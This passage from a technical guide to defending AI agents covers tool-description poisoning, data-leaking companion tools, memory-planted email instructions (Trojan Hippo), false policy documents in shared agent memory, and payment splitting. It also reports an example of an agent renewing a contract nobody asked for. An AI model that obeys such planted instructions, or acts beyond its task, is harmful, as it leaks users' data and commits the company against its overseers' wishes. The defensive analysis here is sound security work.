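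The malicious script could still register a tool and receive a valid credential for it. Attacks through tool descriptions succeeded in 71 of 80 trials with trust labels based on these credentials, compared with 69 without a defence. A model that read the descriptions beforehand stopped all 80 attacks. But an attacker who knew that model's instructions and could keep rewriting the attack got 15 of 16 past it by moving the malicious instruction into the tool's name. The researchers recommend that browsers identify individual scripts and that each site declare which ones it trusts. On npm or the MCP Registry, the company that installs the tool makes that decision.

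### Pinning a tool and approving its changes

The company can require two of its own employees to approve a tool, whatever the publisher does. This works only if the approval covers exact files. A version number is a weak way to identify them, because it depends on the package registry always serving the same file under that number. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* recommends pinning by digest instead, which means that the software accepts only a file with a recorded digest. For the connector, the company could do this:

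1. One employee proposes an entry for the trusted list with the package's name, version and digest. The entry also has the digest of every library the package uses, because a clean connector can load a malicious library.
2. The employee adds a digest of each tool's name, description and input format, written in a canonical form.
3. A second employee examines the package and signs the same entry.
4. The host compares the files with the entry each time it starts the connector, and compares the descriptions each time the connector sends them.
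5. If anything differs, the host disables the connector until two employees have approved the new version.

The description needs its own digest because a server can generate it while running, so the text may change even if the code doesn't. The host should show the approvers the old and new text side by side, since a poisoned description may differ by only one sentence.

SLSA also recommends two-party review for changes to the expected values that a verifier checks against. Otherwise, an attacker could replace the connector's digest on the trusted list without changing the connector itself.

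Pinning delays security fixes along with malicious updates. Thoughtworks suggests a short review period for new versions and a faster route for urgent, verified patches. An attacker might describe a malicious update as an urgent patch, so the fast route should shorten the wait but still require two approvers.

New defaults in the package registries help a little. Trent (2026), in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*, reports that npm's installer stopped running packages' installation scripts automatically in July, and that PyPI now freezes older releases. The npm change stops code that runs during installation, but malicious code can still run when the agent's host starts the connector.

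### When a maintainer is the attacker

An attacker could become one of the two people whose approval is required. Such an attack nearly succeeded on a large scale with xz, a compression tool included in most Linux systems. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began to contribute useful changes. The project's maintainer, Lasse Collin, had little time, and several accounts that probably belonged to the same attacker pressed him to share the work. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 released two versions with a hidden backdoor, which could have let the attacker run commands on some Linux servers through SSH. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 while investigating why SSH logins had slowed by about half a second.

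Jia Tan hid most of the backdoor in test files in the public repository, but put the script that activated it only in the release archives. Building the releases from the repository would have left that script out. Jia Tan could then have added the script to the repository too, but a two-person rule would have required Collin's approval. Collin would have had to recognise malicious code inside compressed test files, some of them deliberately damaged, which nobody can check by reading.

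A two-person rule would have made the attack harder, but the attacker already held one of the two approvals and would have needed only to deceive Collin or get a second false identity appointed. SLSA states that it doesn't currently address reviewers who collude, are tricked or approve without looking. It suggests requiring more reviewers, or more senior ones, but warns of diminishing returns.

SLSA also doesn't cover a publisher who makes malicious software on purpose. Such a publisher can follow every rule by having two accomplices review the code and a trusted platform build it, and the attestation will correctly describe the malicious package. Most of the malicious servers in OX Security's study were malicious from the first version the company saw. For these tools, the only independent approval comes from the customer, so the second employee has to examine what the tool does as well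 as who signed it.

### Remote servers

If the firm runs the connector as a remote server, the company can't pin the code, but it can still pin the tool descriptions and check the server's certificate. StackOne, a software company, explains that the MCP Registry's entry for such a server contains only a web address, with no package to download. A two-of-three rule within the firm might prevent unauthorised changes to the code, but customers couldn't verify that the firm had followed it.

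The Model Context Protocol's security group says it is working on ways to establish that a server is what it claims to be. For now, the company could run its own pinned copy of the connector, if the firm provides one. Otherwise, the company should count the remote server as one endorser and never let it release a payment alone.

### False data in an honest tool

Even if two people review, build and sign the connector correctly, it will return a false account number if somebody has put one in the supplier registry. The company can extend the two-person rule from code to data. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) does this for the documents that agents read. A new document starts as a draft, which agents can't see, and only a reviewer other than its author can publish it. The software enforces this rule when it changes the document's status, so a modified user interface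 can't get around it.

The rule is off by default, so new documents become available to agents immediately, which suits a person working alone. Turning it on takes one line of configuration. Changing that line or the file that lists the reviewers should require two people, as should changing a gate's policy.

If the supplier registry worked this way, a colleague would have to approve any new bank details a clerk entered before the agent could use them. An attacker with the clerk's password couldn't change the details alone, but one with the database administrator's password could still edit the stored record directly. ContextNest keeps a hash chain that can reveal such an edit but not prevent it, so the agent's software would have to check the chain before every payment.

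Sulpovar and colleagues' threat model excludes reviewers who approve false information, and their experiments didn't test the approval rule. In one experiment, when outdated versions were present, selecting only approved, current documents scored 97%, against 90% to 93% for an ordinary search. That is a difference of one or two answers out of 30.

ContextNest also supports documents that tell an agent how to fetch live data through MCP. A reviewer can approve the instruction to look up a supplier's account number, but the agent fetches the number itself only after the review.

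## Harms that two principals do not prevent

An attacker who controls a tool can do harm without the agent proposing anything that a gate would check.

### Tools that leak what they receive

Suppose the agent sends a whole invoice to a currency converter to convert €18,000 to dollars. The converter returns the right amount, but its operator keeps a copy of the invoice. Requiring more endorsers for the payment wouldn't prevent this, because the data left in a call that no one thought needed approval. The postmark-mcp server also leaked the data it received.

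A malicious tool can also obtain data it doesn't need. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, presented at a security conference in February 2026) studies tools that are described as helpers for other tools, so that agents use them together. A "location validator", for example, targets an agent that looks up the nearest airport. Its description says it compares the location in the request with the user's current location, so the agent sends it the user's physical address. Another tool is described as checking the format of stock-market data, but it raises the prices by 10%.

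The researchers built a program called Chord that creates such a companion for a given tool and tests it on an agent. They ran it on 66 real tools from the public collections of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two toolkits for building agents. For each tool, Chord made five attempts to get the agent to call the companion just before the real tool and five to get it called just after. The agent called the companion in at least one attempt for 50 of the 66 tools (just over 75%). The companion collected data connected with 48 tools and falsified the input or output of 45.

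The 66 tools were not malicious. The figures show how easily one malicious tool could reach the others' data, though a tool counted as vulnerable after a single successful attack. The main tests used GPT-4o, now an old model. The malicious tools succeeded less often against two other models, but Li and colleagues attribute this to weaker reasoning. The smaller model often called tools in the wrong order or with invalid arguments. Current models may be more likely to reject malicious tools, but these results give no reason to expect greater ability alone to solve the problem.

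The host can limit each tool to the data it needs. The converter needs an amount and two currencies, so the host can offer it only those three fields, which leave no room for an invoice. Fixed fields are safer than letting a model judge what a tool needs. When the researchers had a model trim the arguments of each call on ten of the tools, companions called before the real tool collected data in 55% of attempts, compared with 49% without trimming. The model probably left the data in because the companions plausibly needed it, as a location validator would need a location. Fixed fields take work to define for every tool, and they can't protect data that a tool needs for its job, such as the emails an email service handles.

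The company can also restrict outgoing traffic, so that a tool on its own machines can connect only to listed addresses. A converter that may contact only an exchange-rate service can't send invoices to an attacker's server. This doesn't help with a remote tool, whose operator already has the data. It probably wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp either, because the copies went out as ordinary email. Somebody also has to maintain the list, and a tool that searches the open web can't have a short one.

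A request to read a web page can leak data. If an attacker gets the agent to open an address that contains a customer's name, the owner of the page learns the name. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore suggests that a travel assistant open only addresses supplied by trusted sources, not addresses it has composed itself.

### Instructions that wait in memory

An agent can also leak data long after its only contact with the attacker. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on email assistants that remember earlier conversations. The attacker sends one email with a hidden instruction, such as to forward anything the user says about taxes. The assistant reads the email and saves the instruction in its memory. When the user asks for help with a tax return, perhaps weeks later, the assistant emails the user's income to the attacker.

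The researchers had a program improve the attack emails over many attempts, then tested them on conversations the program hadn't used. After 100 harmless conversations, the attack still succeeded in 80% to 100% of tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the type of memory, and in 15% to 85% on GPT-5-mini. Both models are now out of date. The rates are also rough, because each of the five topics had only four test cases and reordering the harmless conversations sometimes changed the results a lot.

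The table shows how four defences performed on Gemini with a searchable memory of past conversations. Utility is the average success rate over seven kinds of legitimate task.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Utility | Some kind of task always failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | No |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% | No |
| Save nothing from conversations in which the assistant read email | 5% | 71% | Yes |
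| Limit each stored passage to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | No |
| Block sending once untrusted text has entered the conversation | 0% | 71% | Yes |

The last defence also tracks untrusted text through memory, and it comes with a proof that the attack can't succeed. But its average utility of 71% doesn't show that the defence stops the assistant from reading the inbox and then sending a reply, which is much of what people want from an email assistant.

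A two-principal gate can stop the attack with fewer drawbacks if it covers messages as well as payments. Nobody has endorsed the attacker's address, so the gate blocks the email. Louck reproduced the attack on eight models. It succeeded in 78% of runs without a defence, in 44% when a model judged the content of the memories, and in none with TMA-NM.

Requiring two principals to confirm a recipient doesn't help when the recipient is genuine but the message contains information it shouldn't. If a hidden instruction makes the agent add salary records to a message to the supplier, two principals can truthfully confirm the supplier's address. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that requiring approval before a message is sent doesn't change the fact that the agent has already read sensitive records, or block other ways those records could get out.

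Confidentiality labels address this by recording who may read each piece of data. If R(x) is the set of permitted readers of x, a message that draws on x1 to xn has the readers

R(message) = R(x1) ∩ … ∩ R(xn)

The gate sends a message only if every recipient is allowed to read all the data the message draws on. A supplier, for example, may read its own invoice but not the salary records, so it can't receive a message that draws on both. The same check can apply to what the agent passes to tools.

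Like integrity labels, confidentiality labels spread to whatever the model writes after reading the labelled data, so even harmless messages have to be cleared by someone entitled to release that data. The labels also don't protect data from a compromised tool that is entitled to read it. If the payroll service may read salaries, an attacker who takes over that service can read them too.

### Answers that mislead people

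Suppose a manager asks the agent for the supplier's account number. The compromised registry returns the attacker's number, and the manager gives it to a colleague, who makes the payment by hand. The two-principal requirement does not apply because the agent only answers a question and takes no action that needs approval.

Louck deliberately leaves such answers outside TMA-NM's protection and reports that biased answers remained common under every defence tested. TMA-NM shows where untrusted information in an answer came from, but the registry's false number would carry a trusted label. For facts that people are likely to act on, the agent's software could look for a second source and show the user whether it agrees. This check takes extra time, and busy people may ignore its result, as they do approval prompts.

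An attacker can also plant a false rule for the agents to follow. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested this on a group of three agents that wrote reports from customer records. The attacker uploaded a document to the agents' shared memory, styled as company policy, that required them to include customer identifiers the real policy prohibited. Of 70 such documents, 65 passed every check by a classifier trained to detect poisoned memory. In 59 of those 65 cases, the agents cited the document as their authority and included the identifiers.

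Writing a report may not count as a consequential action, so a gate might never check it. The cause is also hard to find afterwards. In 64 cases of confirmed harm, an automated method for tracing failures attributed every failure to the model, although the fault lay in the memory. A company that trusted this diagnosis might retrain the model and leave the faulty document in memory.

Integrity labels helped when the system stored them with the documents. FIDES lost the label between sessions in 101 of 110 tests, and the attack succeeded in all 101. Storing the label in the memory database blocked the attack in 107 of 110. This supports the earlier objection that FIDES fails against poisoned memory mainly when nobody saves its labels. A confidentiality label on the customer identifiers would add a second safeguard that doesn't depend on recognising the false policy.

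### Warnings that never arrive

Suppose an agent changes a password whenever a monitoring tool reports that somebody has stolen it. An attacker who controls the tool can steal a password and suppress the report. The agent then does nothing, so the two principals have no action to approve. Delaying the report by a day might be enough for the attacker.

The company can use two independent monitoring tools and have the agent act when either one reports a theft. Requiring both tools to agree is safer for payments, but for warnings it would let one compromised tool block the other's report. However, acting on a single report lets a faulty or compromised tool cause unnecessary password changes. A regular "nothing to report" message would reveal a tool that has stopped sending messages, but not one that an attacker has programmed to keep sending that message.

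Information can also be lost before it reaches an approver even when there is no attacker. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example from insurance. An application contains five facts that together call for further review, including a past loss still under investigation. Each step in the process accurately summarises the file it received. One summary gives the loss as $180,000 but omits the investigation, and a later summary omits the loss. The underwriter sees only one of the five facts and accepts the application.

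A second underwriter given the same file would probably accept it too. Kurady and colleagues suggest keeping the original application and redoing the decision from it. They acknowledge that this takes almost as much work as deciding without automation.

### Payments split to stay below the threshold

If a company requires a second approval only above a certain amount, an attacker can avoid it by splitting a large payment, as in the tests of the approval gateway ASU. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) describes a company that requires two approvals for payments of $5,000 or more. The attacker makes five transfers of $4,800 to one account within half an hour. A gate that checks each transfer separately allows all five, and the attacker gets $24,000. *FinVault* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, includes a similar attack in which the agent splits a large transfer to avoid reporting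 it to the authorities.

A cumulative limit compares the running total with the threshold. The gate requires a second approval if

S + a ≥ L

where S is what the company has already paid to that account during a set period, a is the new payment and L is the threshold. In the example, the second transfer would bring the total to $9,600 and require another approval. The attacker would get $4,800.

The gate has to store past payments and look them up each time, which adds some delay. It also has to reserve the amount before paying, or two simultaneous payments could both pass using the old total. Kurady and colleagues point out that aliases and multiple accounts can defeat the calculation, because an attacker with five accounts has five separate totals. A limit on all payments combined would catch this, but it would also interrupt legitimate payments on a busy day.

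Cumulative limits reduce the loss but do not eliminate it. An attacker who takes $249 a day under a daily limit of $250 collects more than $90,000 in a year. A monthly limit would slow the loss. OpenAI recommends enforcing payment thresholds in the payment system, where they also apply to payments that reach it by another route.

A check can also fail because it runs too early. In another of Kurady and colleagues' examples, an insurer refers customers with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The software finds $210,000 and lets the application continue. A later document adds $75,000, but the software does not repeat the check. The gate should therefore calculate the total immediately before the action takes effect.

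### Values assembled from pieces

A gate that looks for untrusted sources can miss an account number that the model has pieced together from several notes. Louck suggests attaching an unforgeable token to each value, so that the system can follow the token instead of comparing text, but leaves the full version to future work. In one set of experiments, the program compared text, so an attacker could evade the check by disguising the value.

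Payments allow a simpler solution. The agent can name a supplier record, and the gate can fetch the account number from it and count the endorsers. The model then never writes an account number, so it can't assemble a false one. This doesn't work for values that the model has to compose, such as the text of a letter.

A series of reasonable judgements can also produce a misleading value. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurer that sends any application with three or more problems to a senior employee. The software finds four. Later steps resolve one, remove another as a duplicate and drop a third as too minor to count. The final check finds only one problem, so the application goes through the normal process.

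To catch this, the final check has to count the problems again from the original records, which it can't do if an earlier step deleted the problems it dismissed. Some of the decisions also require judgement, and a second model similar to the first may repeat the first model's mistakes.

### Harmful actions that the policy allows

OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to expire. The agent needs the service for its work, so it renews the subscription. The policy permits the vendor and the amount, but the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to make. Two principals could confirm the vendor's account number without considering whether the company wanted the contract.

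The control here is to limit the agent's authority to its task. Its credentials might let it pay approved invoices but not make new purchases, so a person would have to decide on the renewal. Somebody has to define these limits for each task, and limits that are too narrow stop legitimate work. OpenAI warns that frustrated employees may then switch to tools with fewer controls.

No policy will anticipate every harmful action, so it helps to make actions reversible. The system can move deleted files to a holding area for 30 days, just as the bank can hold payments to new accounts. The supplier then waits longer for its money, and the company has to store files it no longer wants. The delay is useful only if somebody checks the action before it becomes final. Holding an action also can't undo a disclosure, because the recipient may already have copied the data. OpenAI therefore suggests judging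 an agent by the most serious outcome it can cause before someone else has to make a decision.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Despite its name, the Agents Rule of Two doesn't require two principals. It limits the combination of capabilities an agent has in a single session. Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these three properties:

- **A:** It can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
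- **C:** It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An attacker who wants to steal data through prompt injection needs a way to get an instruction in, data to steal and a way to send it out. Removing any one of the three stops this attack. If a task requires all three in one session, Meta says the agent should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval.

Each pair of capabilities that Meta's rule allows leaves the agent restricted in some way. Meta's travel assistant can read untrusted content and access private data, so it has to ask before booking anything. A research assistant can browse the web freely and act on what it finds, but has little access to private data. A coding agent can access and change internal systems, but reads only material from authors the company trusts. Meta acknowledges that the rule is hard to apply to background tasks, where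 asking a person is disruptive or ineffective, and that people may confirm a warning without thinking.

The supplier payment agent has all three properties in the Agents Rule of Two if it reads emailed invoices, looks up supplier records and makes payments. The company could remove the first property, processing untrustworthy input, by having employees enter the invoices by hand, and the rule would then let the agent pay without supervision. But if an attacker controls the supplier registry, the agent is still processing untrustworthy input without the company knowing. The rule doesn't protect the payment from this attack, but requiring a second endorsement of the account number does.

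Memory creates a similar problem, because the rule applies to one session at a time. An assistant might read email in one session and, in a later one, have access to private data (B) and permission to send messages (C). The later session appears to have only those two properties, but if it loads a memory that came from an attacker's email, it also has untrusted input (A). The Trojan Hippo attack works this way. To apply the rule correctly, the system has to store each memory's origin and count any session that loads an untrusted memory as having property A.
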